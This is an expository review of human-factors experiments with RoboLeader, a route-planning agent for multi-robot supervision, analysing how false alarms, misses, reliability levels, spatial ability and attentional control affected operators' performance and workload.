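The convoy assistance experiment was the only one of the three in which operators with RoboLeader did better at their other work, which here was watching for threats. Each of the 30 participants commanded the three-vehicle convoy in three missions: one without help, one in which RoboLeader kept the vehicles properly spaced, and one in which it also proposed routes.

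*Human-agent teaming for robot management in multitasking environments* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) found that participants detected more targets with either kind of help than with none. They also reported a reliably higher workload when they managed the vehicles by hand. Workload differed in the same direction in the other two experiments, so lower workload is RoboLeader's most consistent benefit after better performance on the delegated task.

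Operators found more targets even when RoboLeader managed only the spacing, so the gain in threat detection doesn't show that help with routes was valuable. Chen and colleagues credit the agent with better target detection and lower workload, but not with better situation awareness. Noticing more armed people near the vehicle is part of being aware of the surroundings, but it doesn't mean that the commander better understood where the convoy was and what would happen next.

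The improvement likely came from the kind of work RoboLeader took over. Keeping three moving vehicles at set distances requires frequent small adjustments, and RoboLeader made them without asking for approval, so the commander could look away from the vehicles for longer and watch for threats. In the four-and-eight-robot experiment, RoboLeader removed only an occasional task, and in the moving-target experiment it gave operators a stream of plans to judge. The three experiments also differed in many other ways, including the number of robots and how targets appeared. Testing this explanation directly would require an experiment such as one with the same convoy in which the commander had to approve every change in spacing.

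In *Human-automation interaction for multiple robot control*, Wright, Chen and Barnes (2018) also examined how three levels of assistance affected people supervising a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles. Performance generally improved and reported workload fell as assistance increased. At the highest level, however, some of the participants' behaviour suggested that they were becoming complacent and withdrawing from the task. The researchers concluded that moderate assistance improved performance, but higher levels encouraged complacency.

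Eye tracking made this evidence more informative than the click counts in the first experiment, and it revealed differences between individuals that the questionnaires missed. By itself, it still cannot show that operators were looking too little. A commander who has learned that the agent handles the route well may have good reason to look at it less, and would be worse off for doing so only if the agent made an error.

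## False alarms and misses: two ways for the agent to be wrong

In the imperfect-agent experiment, Chen and Barnes compared the effects of false alarms (needless recommendations) and misses (no recommendation when a route has to change). *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) first reported the results, and the 2012 journal article that the Army Research Laboratory reprinted describes them in full.

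### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

A route-planning agent repeatedly decides whether a robot needs a new route. It makes a hit when it recommends a necessary change, and a correct rejection when it recommends nothing and the current routes are fine. Its reliability is the number of hits and correct rejections divided by the total number of hits, correct rejections, false alarms and misses.

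Designers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. An agent that proposes a detour at the slightest sign of trouble will miss few dangers, but many of its detours will be unnecessary. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that designers of alarms for safety-critical work usually accept false alarms in order to miss as few dangerous events as possible, with the result that most of the alarms are false.

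### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on such a system. Compliance is acting on the agent's recommendation. Reliance is assuming that nothing needs doing when the agent makes no recommendation. Both terms describe behavior, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that they imply nothing about feelings such as trust. An operator who distrusts an agent may still accept its routes for lack of time.

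*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) sets out the standard prediction that false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance. After false alarms, people should respond to recommendations late or ignore them. After misses, they can't trust that silence means nothing has happened, so they should watch for events themselves and do their other work less well because they have less attention for it.

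If reliance and compliance are separate kinds of dependence, false alarms should not affect reliance and misses should not affect compliance. Dixon and Wickens had tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an alarm. More misses weakened only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to weaken both. But the measures were not sensitive enough to establish whether the two are separate.

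Dixon and colleagues therefore ran a more sensitive experiment with 32 students, who used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting while monitoring a single gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to work out its value and decide whether it was within a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. One group had no help. The others had a spoken alarm that was either perfect or right 60% of the time. The imperfect alarms made either only false alarms or only misses.

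When the alarm correctly signaled a failure, people with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). People with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also controlled the ball worse than people with the perfect alarm while the alarm was silent, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge. False alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that they did more damage overall than misses.

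Researchers suggest that false alarms may reduce trust in the whole system because they interrupt people and are easier to notice than misses. Someone who keeps hearing false alarms may decide that the system is error-prone and stop trusting it even when it gives no alarm.

### A hypothetical mission with ten events

False alarms and misses create different work for an operator. Suppose that in a 30-minute mission with ten events, a 60% reliable agent responds correctly to six and wrongly to four. Looking at the map takes the operator five seconds, and drawing a route by hand takes 30.

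In one version, the four errors are needless recommendations and the six correct responses are necessary ones. For each of the ten recommendations, the operator checks the map for a hostile or urgent area that would justify a new route, and rejects the recommendation if there is none. These checks take 50 seconds in all. Between recommendations, the operator can ignore the map and search for insurgents because this agent never misses an event.

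Now suppose the four errors are misses. This agent never raises a false alarm, so the operator can accept its six proposals without checking them. But the operator does not know when the other four events will occur, and has to look at the map once a minute to find each of them within a minute. The 30 looks take 150 seconds and drawing the four missing routes takes another 120, for a total of four and a half minutes instead of 50 seconds. The operator also has to break off the search for insurgents at least 30 times.

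If the operator doesn't catch the error, a false alarm wastes time on a needless detour, while a miss may send a robot into a hostile area or leave an urgent area unsearched.

A different display could reverse the comparison. If checking each proposal took a minute of study, but a flashing light marked every real event, misses would be easy to find and false alarms would take up a third of the mission. The operator might then start to reject every proposal unread, including the six good ones.

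### Four imperfect versions of RoboLeader

Chen and Barnes randomly assigned the 40 participants (23 men and 17 women) to the four versions of RoboLeader. Each person completed one mission with friendly soldiers in the town and one without. In each mission, they had to find ten insurgents while dealing with route changes, gauges and recorded questions.

The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. They described the 90% versions as "fairly but not always reliable" and the 60% versions as "not always reliable". Participants therefore did not have to discover the agent's weakness themselves, as they might with a new system in the field.

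| Version of RoboLeader | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, 60% | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| False-alarm-prone, 90% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Miss-prone, 60% | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Miss-prone, 90% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 18 of 20 |

The article gives the number of correct rejections only for the 60% false-alarm-prone version. The other figures in that column are the values needed to produce the stated reliability. For the miss-prone versions, the article mentions only ten real events per mission, and an agent that responds to two of them would be 20% reliable on those events alone, not 60%. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues suggests how the researchers arrived at 60%. Its miss-prone alarm caught 8 failures, missed 32 and correctly stayed silent 40 times, so it was right in 48 of 80 cases, or 60%.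 RoboLeader's figures have the same proportions if staying silent on ten occasions without an event counts as correct.

Agents with the same reliability therefore behaved very differently. At 60% reliability, the false-alarm-prone version recommended every necessary change, while the miss-prone version left the operator to discover and draw eight out of ten routes. At both reliability levels, miss-prone missions also contained twice as many errors and real events as false-alarm-prone ones.

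### Which error hurt which task

The table shows the average of the four published means for each kind of agent (two levels of reliability, with and without soldiers). The lowest and highest of these means are in brackets. In the last column, F compares the difference between groups with the variation among people in the same group, so a larger F is stronger evidence that the kind of error mattered.

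| Measure | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone | Effect of the kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route changes, % correct | 96.7 (95.0–98.3) | 71.0 (65.0–76.0) | F = 161.7, p = .0001 |
| Insurgents found, % | 83.5 (72.0–96.0) | 58.8 (52.0–73.0) | F = 45.7, p = .0001 |
| Situation awareness questions, % correct | 20.0 (16.0–26.0) | 34.5 (30.0–40.0) | F = 8.5, p = .003 |
| Recorded questions, % correct | 84.3 (80.7–87.7) | 84.8 (82.3–87.7) | No reliable effect |
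| Time to reset a gauge, seconds | 4.2 (3.9–4.5) | 3.6 (2.9–4.5) | None reported |
| Workload, out of 100 | 69.3 (60.0–79.4) | 76.1 (71.0–79.8) | None reported |

Misses harmed route handling far more than false alarms did. Chen and colleagues had already mentioned this result in their January 2011 report on the moving-target experiment, where they wrote that finding a safe route suffered more when RoboLeader failed to provide information than when it provided incorrect information.

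Operators seem to have dealt with the false alarms almost perfectly. The published means and standard deviations for the false-alarm-prone versions fit scores out of nine at 60% reliability and out of six at 90%, which match the number of recommendations RoboLeader made per mission. The score therefore probably counts both accepting a necessary route and rejecting an unnecessary one. If so, the ten people with the 60% version made only six mistakes in 180 decisions. The article's text describes the score as the share of routes that participants "edited", which could mean that they accepted the false alarms. But its table labels the figures as percentages correct, and Chen and Barnes note that operators could easily verify a recommendation.

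Operators with a miss-prone agent also found fewer insurgents, about six of the ten in a mission, compared with more than eight for those with a false-alarm-prone agent. This agrees with the standard prediction that misses draw attention away from other tasks.

People with a miss-prone agent did reliably better only on situation awareness. Chen and Barnes infer that these operators looked at the map more often, which helped them answer questions about their robots but left less time for the videos. Drawing routes by hand may also have helped them remember where the robots were. They still answered fewer than two of the five questions correctly on average, compared with one for people with a false-alarm-prone agent.

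There was no comparable sign that misses harmed performance on the recorded questions or the gauges. Watching the map seems to have interfered mostly with the operators' video search, perhaps because both required looking at different parts of the same screen for long periods. Operators heard the recorded questions at fixed intervals, so they did not have to look for them.

Operators performed very differently with the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone agents, but their reported trust in the two did not differ significantly. The miss-prone groups rated their workload about seven points higher on average, although the article reports a statistically significant effect on workload only for RoboLeader's level of reliability and for crowding.

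### Why misses did more harm than false alarms

Chen and Barnes attribute much of the result to how operators could check RoboLeader. A red or blue square appeared on the map for every real event, but not for false alarms. A recommendation therefore prompted the operator to look for a square, and the operator could see at a glance whether the recommended route was necessary. When a miss-prone agent missed an event, operators got no such prompt. They had to notice a new square on a map they had seen many times, while they watched four videos, reset gauges and answered questions.

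This explanation can also account for the opposite result in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where false alarms were harder to catch than misses, unlike in RoboLeader's. Participants had to do mental arithmetic to check an alarm, and they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They overlooked only 5% of the failures that the alarm missed, because they had just one gauge to watch and a failure lasted at least 18 seconds unless they detected it.

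An earlier experiment by Chen and Peter Terrence provides some further support. They put the robot controls and a gunner's display on separate monitors, which made checking harder than on RoboLeader's single screen. Some participants complied less with an aid prone to false alarms, and Chen and Barnes suggest that being able to verify advice so easily kept RoboLeader's operators from doing the same. In both experiments, the harm also depended on the person's attentional control.

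Operators with a miss-prone agent may have found fewer insurgents partly because they had more to do. They had ten real events to deal with per mission instead of five, and they faced twice as many errors. The comparison between the two miss-prone versions suggests that the extra work was not the whole reason. At 60% reliability, operators had to find and draw eight routes themselves, compared with two at 90%, but they did not find reliably fewer insurgents. If six extra routes made little difference to the search, five extra events are unlikely to explain why the miss-prone groups found only 59% of the insurgents when the others found 84%.

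A fairer experiment would use the same ten real events in every mission and either remove four of RoboLeader's recommendations or add four needless ones. The number of errors and the number of necessary changes would be the same in both conditions, so any difference between the conditions would have to come from the kind of error.

The experiment could also have missed some of the harm from false alarms. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the clearest effect of false alarms was delay, because people hesitated even when the alarm was right. Chen and Barnes report how many routes operators handled correctly, but not how quickly. An operator who took 20 seconds to accept a good detour would score the same as one who took two, although the robot might have reached the hostile area by then.

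### How much the level of reliability mattered

The kind of error the agent made affected the handling of routes much more than its reliability did, though the effect of reliability was also statistically significant (F = 7.4, p = .01). Chen and Barnes measure each effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. It was .82 for the kind of error and .18 for reliability.

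Raising the agent's reliability from 60% to 90% improved route handling only when the agent was miss-prone. With that agent, operators handled 66% of routes correctly at 60% reliability and 76% at 90%. With the false-alarm-prone agent, they handled 97% correctly at both levels, which left little room for improvement.

This gain is surprisingly small. In each mission, the 90% version recommended six more of the ten necessary routes than the 60% version, yet operators got only one more right. If accepting a good recommendation counted as correct, an operator who accepted everything from the 90% version without looking at the map would have scored 80%. The group averaged less, so its members must have mishandled some recommendations.

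They may also have missed nearly all of the silent events. If they handled their eight recommendations as well as the false-alarm groups handled theirs, they would have got almost eight routes right from these alone, so hardly any of their score could have come from the other two events. Operators with the 60% version, by contrast, must have found more than half of their eight silent events to reach their score. This would fit complacency, since people may stop looking for misses when misses are rare, but it is only a possibility because the article does not separate the events that RoboLeader handled from those it missed.

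Lower reliability also made the work feel more demanding (F = 4.8, p = .036). With the miss-prone agent, mean workload was 79 at 60% reliability and 73 at 90%. But reliability had no statistically significant effect on the share of insurgents that operators found, on situation awareness or on the recorded questions. Operators with the miss-prone agent found 55% of the insurgents at 60% reliability and 63% at 90%, but an experiment with ten people per group could easily fail to confirm a difference of that size. For the gauges, the effect of reliability depended on how crowded the scene was, though this result was barely significant (p = .047).

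A larger gap in reliability had clearer effects in another study of people supervising several robots. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared 90% with 50% reliability in a task where robots sometimes failed and needed help. The more reliable system helped operators resolve more of the failures and turn to urgent events in time. More frequent alerts also improved their performance but increased their workload.

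### The claim that 70% is the limit

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Later authors cite this figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, gives the threshold as 70% to 75%.

A poor aid can be worse than none, even though people could ignore it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often keep using flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. They then accept some of its errors. Even people who try to ignore a bad alarm have to hear it, and it may interrupt them at a bad moment.

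The imperfect-agent experiment cannot confirm or refute the 70% threshold for RoboLeader because, although it tested 60% and 90% reliability, no group worked without the agent. Operators with the 60% miss-prone version did badly, but they might have done even worse if they had had to find and draw all ten routes themselves. The first RoboLeader experiment had an unaided group, but its operators had no gauges or recorded questions, so they can't serve as a comparison.

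Dixon and colleagues did include an unaided group, and their results suggest that one threshold for all aids is too simple. The false-alarm-prone and miss-prone alarms were equally far below the threshold at 60%, but only the false-alarm-prone one made people reliably worse at detecting failures than having no alarm.

Route planners give another reason for doubt because they provide a solution as well as a warning. RoboLeader's 60% false-alarm-prone version drew a route for every event that required one, and operators apparently rejected its needless proposals easily. They would probably not have done better by drawing every route themselves. The 70% figure is better read as a caution about typical alarms than as a minimum standard for agents such as RoboLeader.

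### Friendly soldiers in the scene

Each mission contained about 600 civilians, and the more crowded one added about 600 friendly soldiers. The soldiers carried weapons, so operators could no longer identify an insurgent just by looking for an armed person and had to check the clothing as well.

Operators found fewer insurgents when soldiers were present (F = 12.2, p = .001) and reported a higher workload (F = 7.7, p = .009). With the 90% miss-prone agent, for example, they found 73% of the insurgents without soldiers and 52% with them. The researchers changed both the number of people and their resemblance to the targets at once, so it is unclear which caused the difficulty.

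Crowding did not reliably change how well operators handled routes. This makes sense because the soldiers appeared in the videos, while operators found route events on the map. An agent that plans routes better would do little to help with a crowded video, although it might give operators more time to look at it.

Operators also clicked on fewer video pictures when soldiers were present, probably because each enlarged picture took longer to search. This drop in the more demanding mission is another reason not to treat a low number of clicks as a sign of complacency.

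### Later evidence on which error is worse

More recent research supports Meyer's distinction but does not show that one kind of error is always worse. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis, related people's behaviour to two measures that are more informative than overall reliability. People complied more with an aid when a larger share of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value), and relied on it more when a larger share of its silences were correct (its negative predictive value).

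By these measures, an operator in the imperfect-agent experiment had as much reason to doubt a recommendation from the false-alarm-prone agent as to doubt silence from the miss-prone agent. At 60% reliability, five of the first agent's nine recommendations were correct, as were ten of the second agent's 18 silences if the ten quiet moments count, or 56% for each. At 90% reliability, both figures were 83%. But the operator can check a recommendation once, while silence lasts for most of the mission and may stop being correct at any moment.

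Schuler also found that people checked an aid against other information more often when it was less accurate, and that misses had a stronger effect than false alarms. The difference was only suggestive (p = 0.08), but it is consistent with RoboLeader's results, in which operators apparently watched the map more closely when the agent was prone to misses. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately. That fits Meyer's original distinction better than the finding by Dixon and colleagues that false alarms weaken both kinds of dependence.

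Studies of drivers have produced mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which the warnings included both misses and false alarms. The results were consistent with the idea that many false alarms lower compliance, but participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites a study in which false alarms were beneficial, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a critical event.

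That result exposes a limit of the RoboLeader experiment, in which no version of the agent made both false alarms and misses. Operators knew which kind of error to expect, so they could safely trust either every recommendation or the absence of one. A real route planner would probably make both kinds of error. Its operator would have to check the recommendations and also keep watching the map, because simply waiting for a recommendation would no longer be safe. Showing the reasons for each recommendation might make it faster to check, but would not help the operator notice an event that the agent had missed.

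The consequences of an error matter too. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes research on how people rate an AI system that detects people on railway tracks. After danger had strongly affected the ratings in a first experiment, the researchers expected people to judge false alarms less harshly than misses, because false alarms presumably pose less danger. The RoboLeader experiment gave operators little sense of the consequences, because they lost only points when a simulated robot entered a hostile area. A commander who could lose a vehicle might accept many more needless recommendations to avoid one miss.

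## Which operators did better: spatial ability and attentional control

Operators who did the same mission with the same version of RoboLeader often got very different results. In the first experiment, operators with RoboLeader and eight robots found an average of 5.5 insurgents, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so someone one standard deviation above the mean found more than twice as many as someone one below it. The researchers tried to explain these differences with two traits, spatial ability and attentional control. They also looked at how often people played video games and, in one report, at gender.

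Earlier work gave the researchers reason to expect an effect. In 2002 Lathan and Tracey found that people with higher spatial ability steered a robot through a maze faster and with fewer errors, and suggested that the military select robot operators partly on this basis. Chen and Barnes recount that Air Force researchers later interviewed 53 experts on flying drones and operating their sensors, who named spatial ability as important for both jobs. In an Air Force survey, experts also ranked attentional control among the most important abilities.

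### Two tests and a questionnaire

Participants took two tests of spatial ability, which is skill at mentally rotating objects and judging directions. In the Cube Comparison Test, they had three minutes to decide whether each of 21 pairs of cubes showed the same cube in two positions or two different cubes. The researchers modelled the Spatial Orientation Test on a test of compass directions by Gugerty and Brooks. It had 32 questions on a computer, which recorded accuracy and response time. Operators of ground robots also need to judge directions. If a robot is driving south, for instance, a street on the left of its video picture leads east.

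The researchers combined the two test results into a single score. In their 2011 report, Chen and colleagues cite a dissertation for the claim that the tests measure different aspects of spatial ability. The combined score therefore can't show whether an operator benefited from being good at rotating objects or at judging directions.

The researchers measured attentional control, the skill of focusing and shifting attention, with Derryberry and Reed's questionnaire of about 20 statements. Participants answered each on a four-step scale from "almost never" to "always". The version in Chen and colleagues' 2010 report includes statements about whether noise makes it hard to concentrate, whether the person can switch quickly between tasks, and whether it is easy to read or write while talking on the phone.

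This questionnaire measures what people say about their attention, which may differ from how well they control it, so the researchers usually call the trait "perceived attentional control". They report good internal reliability (an alpha of .88), meaning that a person's answers to different statements tend to agree, but people can be consistently wrong about themselves. A timed test of switching between tasks would have been a useful check.

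### What each trait predicted

The table covers the first four experiments. Its figures come from the 2010 and 2011 reports, the two 2012 articles in the Army Research Laboratory's collection, and a paper on the convoy assistance experiment, *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013). As before, a larger F is stronger evidence. The second number in brackets after F is slightly smaller than the number of people in the analysis.

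| Experiment | Trait | Outcome | Direction | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-and-eight-robot (30 people) | Spatial ability | Insurgents found | Higher ability, more found | F(1,26) = 6.633, p < .05 |
| | Spatial ability | Explosive devices found | Higher ability, more found | F(1,26) = 10.656, p < .005 |
| | Attentional control | Workload | Higher control, lower workload | F(1,26) = 7.229, p < .05 |
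| | Attentional control | Insurgents and explosive devices found | None | Not significant |
| | Both | Situation awareness | None | Not significant |
| Imperfect-agent (40 people) | Spatial ability | Routes handled correctly | Higher ability, more correct | F(1,35) = 7.5, p = .008 |
| | Spatial ability | Insurgents found | Higher ability, more found | F(1,35) = 4.1, p = .045 |
| | Spatial ability | All tasks together | None | Not significant |
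| | Attentional control | Routes, miss-prone agent | Higher control, more correct | F(1,18) = 6.0, p = .04 |
| | Attentional control | Routes, false-alarm-prone agent | None | Not significant |
| | Attentional control | Time to reset a gauge | Higher control, faster | F(1,35) = 84.7, p = .0001 |
| | Attentional control | All tasks together | Higher control, better | F(5,33) = 3.60, p = .011 |
| Moving-target (28 people) | Both | Surrounding the truck | None | Not significant |
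| | Spatial ability | Insurgents found | None in the 2011 report; higher ability, more found in the 2012 article | F(1,23) = 6.42, p < .05 (2012) |
| | Attentional control | Insurgents found | None in the 2011 report | Not significant |
| Convoy assistance (30 people) | Spatial ability | Situation awareness | Rose with more help from RoboLeader among people with lower ability | No such trend among people with higher ability |

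The gauge result is probably weaker than it looks. The article gives an F of 84.7, but its partial eta squared of .31 corresponds to an F of about 16, which would still be strong evidence.

For the moving-target experiment, the 2011 report found no effect of spatial ability or attentional control on surrounding the truck or finding insurgents. The 2012 article also found no effect on surrounding the truck, but it found that people with higher spatial ability detected more insurgents. The two publications also give different figures for the share of insurgents that operators found, so the researchers may have rescored the search in between. If the later figures are right, operators with higher spatial ability did better at finding targets in all three experiments that had them search the robots' videos.

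The results for attentional control are less consistent. In the first experiment, it was related only to workload. With eight robots, operators with lower attentional control reported more demand on five of the workload questionnaire's six scales, especially frustration, effort and time pressure. But both measures are self-reports, and people who describe themselves as good at concentrating may also be inclined to describe a mission as manageable, whatever their actual skill. The gauge result from the imperfect-agent experiment is better evidence that the attentional control questionnaire reflects a real ability, because the computer measured the response times.

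### Why spatial ability might help with searching

Chen and her co-authors think that people with higher spatial ability scan a display more effectively. An operator with four videos, a map and several other tasks can look at only one thing at a time. Someone who takes in each picture faster can return to each one sooner, and so has a better chance of seeing an insurgent before the robot drives past.

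If this explanation is right, the differences should be larger when there is more to scan, and two results from the imperfect-agent experiment fit this. People with higher spatial ability had a larger advantage in finding insurgents when the scene also contained friendly soldiers (F(1,37) = 6.09, p = .018). Their advantage in handling routes was largest with the 60% miss-prone agent, which left operators to notice eight of the ten events on the map themselves. They handled 74% of these routes correctly, compared with 56% for people with lower spatial ability. But only ten people worked with that agent, so each percentage comes from about five people if the researchers split the group evenly.

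Scanning speed would matter less for surrounding the slow truck, because an operator who looked back at the map half a minute late could still correct the plan. Chen and colleagues expect that spatial ability would have mattered more with a faster truck. RoboLeader also helped with the routes in three of the four conditions, which would have hidden some of the differences between operators.

The direct evidence for faster scanning, clicks on the small video pictures, is weaker. People with higher spatial ability clicked more often, with a correlation of .448 in the first experiment and .33 in the second. The published p-values (.006 and .019) match one-sided tests, which look for a relation only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give values about twice as large, still below .05. A more serious problem is that the number of clicks in the first experiment did not reliably predict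 the number of targets found. In addition, people with higher spatial ability clicked more only when they worked without RoboLeader, yet they found more targets with or without it. If frequent clicking caused their advantage, the advantage should have shrunk when the extra clicks disappeared.

Spatial ability may also have helped operators connect the videos with the map. In the first experiment, operators who saw an insurgent only had to click on the figure, and the program placed it on the map. They had to mark explosive devices on the map by hand, which meant working out where the robot was and which way its camera pointed. Spatial ability had a larger F for explosive devices (10.656) than for insurgents (6.633), which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so this is only a hint. Recording how long operators took to mark each device,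 and how far off their marks were, would help separate map skill from scanning speed.

### Attentional control and the two kinds of error

The laboratory had found a more complicated pattern for attentional control before it tested an imperfect RoboLeader. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The effects of imperfect automation on concurrent performance*, asked participants to work as both a vehicle's gunner and a robot operator while also handling communications. An automatic aid alerted the gunner to possible targets through on-screen signals and vibrations on the body. The aid was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others.

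False alarms did more harm than misses to people with high attentional control, while the reverse was true for people with low attentional control. The journal version, published in *Ergonomics* in 2009, reports the same interaction. In a later summary, Chen and colleagues add that people with low attentional control did better than those with high control when using the false-alarm-prone aid.

People who are better at managing their attention probably did worse with an aid that gave false alarms because they depended on it less. Suppose an aid gives ten alerts, five of which are real. An operator who follows every alert wastes some time but sees all five targets. An operator who feels able to search unaided may start to ignore the alerts, and will then miss any of those targets they don't find themselves. Now suppose the aid detects only two targets out of ten and never gives a false alarm.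 An operator who waits for alerts finds two targets, while one who keeps searching may find several more.

Chen and Barnes explain the behaviour of people with low attentional control with the idea of the "cognitive miser", which they take from Feldman Barrett and colleagues. Such people try to reduce how much information they handle, for example by letting the automation watch for events on their behalf. This hurts their performance little when the automation reports every real event, but much more when it misses some.

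Only half of this pattern appeared again in the imperfect-agent experiment. Misses again did more harm to people with low attentional control. With the 60% miss-prone agent, they handled 60% of routes correctly, compared with 73% for people with high control. At 90% reliability, both groups handled 76% correctly. Among the 20 people with a miss-prone agent, those with high attentional control also performed better across all the tasks combined (F(5,14) = 4.50, p = .012). But false alarms did not do more harm to people with high attentional control, who performed about as well as the others.

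Chen and Barnes attribute the difference to how easily operators could check RoboLeader's recommendations on its single screen. This is plausible, but the route scores with the false-alarm-prone agent were so close to perfect that such an effect could hardly have shown up in them.

Chen and Barnes found a significant effect of attentional control in the miss-prone groups but not in the false-alarm-prone groups. These separate results don't establish that the effect differed between the two kinds of error, because that would require a direct test of the difference, which their article does not report.

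It is also unclear whether people with low attentional control relied too much on RoboLeader. Leaving the map to the agent to save effort should have given them more attention for the videos, gauges and recorded questions, but with a miss-prone agent they did worse across the tasks. Their answers to the trust questionnaire were no different from those of people with high attentional control. In the moving-target experiment, they accepted no more of RoboLeader's plans than the others did.

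Chen and Barnes therefore suspect limited ability more than a deliberate strategy. People with poor attentional control may be worse at noticing new squares on the map while busy with other tasks. This explanation fits the results better than the cognitive miser explanation. It also makes the practical problem harder, because telling operators to trust the agent less would not help people who are already trying to watch the map.

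### Whether RoboLeader helped weaker operators more

The RoboLeader experiments contain signs that an agent can either narrow or widen the performance gap between operators. It could narrow the gap by taking over work that some operators find difficult, or widen it if strong operators have more attention left to use its help.

In the first experiment, people with higher spatial ability found slightly more explosive devices with RoboLeader than without it, while those with lower ability did not. The difference was not significant (F(1,26) = 2.545, p = .12). In the moving-target experiment, people with lower spatial ability found fewer insurgents as RoboLeader gave more help with the truck, and people with higher ability found more. Chen and Barnes describe these as trends and suggest that even a highly automated RoboLeader required a lot of visual attention, which people with lower spatial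 ability could spare less easily.

Under full automation, participants with higher spatial ability also changed or rejected more of RoboLeader's routes, 54% compared with 41% for those with lower ability (r = .464). They may have been better at spotting flaws in a plan, but overruling RoboLeader more often was not associated with better performance.

In the convoy assistance experiment, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that people with lower spatial ability became more aware of the situation as RoboLeader did more, while those with higher ability did not. The reason may again be the kind of work that RoboLeader took over. If so, operators with lower spatial ability benefit from an agent that removes visual work, as in the convoy, and do worse with one that replaces drawing with checking, as in the truck experiment. However, the two trends are in different measures, one in targets found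 and the other in answers to questions. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of help.

### Video games and gender

The researchers classed people who played video games daily or weekly as frequent gamers and everyone else as infrequent gamers. Earlier studies had found that players of action games were better at following several moving objects and at dividing their attention.

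In the moving-target experiment, 70% of frequent gamers surrounded the truck without RoboLeader's help, compared with 43% of infrequent gamers. But the experiment had 20 frequent gamers and only eight infrequent ones. The percentages fit 14 successes out of 20 and three out of seven, so one infrequent gamer is apparently missing from the count. Two more successes among the infrequent gamers would have removed the gap.

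Chen and colleagues report this difference as significant, with a chi-squared value of 3.857 and a sample size of seven. A comparison of the two groups should include all 27 people. Comparing three successes in seven with a fixed success rate of 75% gives exactly the published value, but it ignores the uncertainty about frequent gamers' true success rate. An ordinary comparison of 14 out of 20 with three out of seven gives a chi-squared value of about 1.6 and a p-value of about .2, so the experiment does not show that gamers were better at catching the truck.

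The evidence that gamers had better situation awareness is somewhat stronger. Frequent gamers answered more questions correctly in the moving-target experiment (F(2,24) = 3.48, p < .05), with no difference between daily and weekly players. In the convoy experiment, frequent players of action games were also more aware of the situation. In the first experiment, frequent gamers did better only in the group of about 15 people who had RoboLeader, and in the imperfect-agent experiment their lead was not significant (p = .076). The direction is consistent, but none of these experiments can show that playing games improved awareness, because people who already follow fast-moving scenes well may enjoy games more and play them more often.

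In the imperfect-agent experiment, frequent gamers also did better across the tasks as a whole (F(5,34) = 2.42, p = .04), including the gauges. In a 2010 study by Cummings, Clare and Hart, frequent gamers agreed more often with an automated planner for drones. Chen and Barnes suggest that the gamers in their first experiment may likewise have cooperated better with RoboLeader. A tendency to agree would help with a reliable agent but could be a weakness with one that makes mistakes.

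In the first experiment, which had 17 men and 13 women, women reported a higher workload than men (F(1,28) = 12.162, p < .005). Women rated their workload at 75 with four robots and 77 with eight, while men rated theirs at 56 and 63. Women also reported more frustration, whether they had four robots or eight. With four robots, they rated their own performance lower than men did.

This gap in ratings is large, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many targets men and women each found, so readers cannot tell whether the women's lower opinion of their performance was justified. The gap may also have more to do with experience than with gender. The 2012 article on the same experiment reports that frequent gamers rated their workload lower than infrequent gamers did, and it does not discuss gender. If more of the men played games often, the two findings could largely reflect the same difference.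 The moving-target experiment could not resolve this because only three of its 28 participants were women.

### Selecting operators or changing the job

Chen and Barnes support Lathan and Tracey's suggestion that the military should prefer people with higher spatial ability as robot operators. To help people who score lower, they also recommend investigating both training in attention management and spatial skills and displays that use more than one sense.

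The case for selecting operators by spatial ability rests mainly on the search results. In the first experiment, the partial eta squared for spatial ability and all targets combined was .254, which corresponds to a correlation of about .50. If scores were normally distributed, about 67% of people in the top half on the spatial tests would also be in the top half at finding targets, compared with 50% if the tests predicted nothing. In the imperfect-agent experiment, where the effect was .104, the figure would be about 60%. Selecting operators by these tests would somewhat improve search performance across a large group, but it would also turn away many people who would have searched well.

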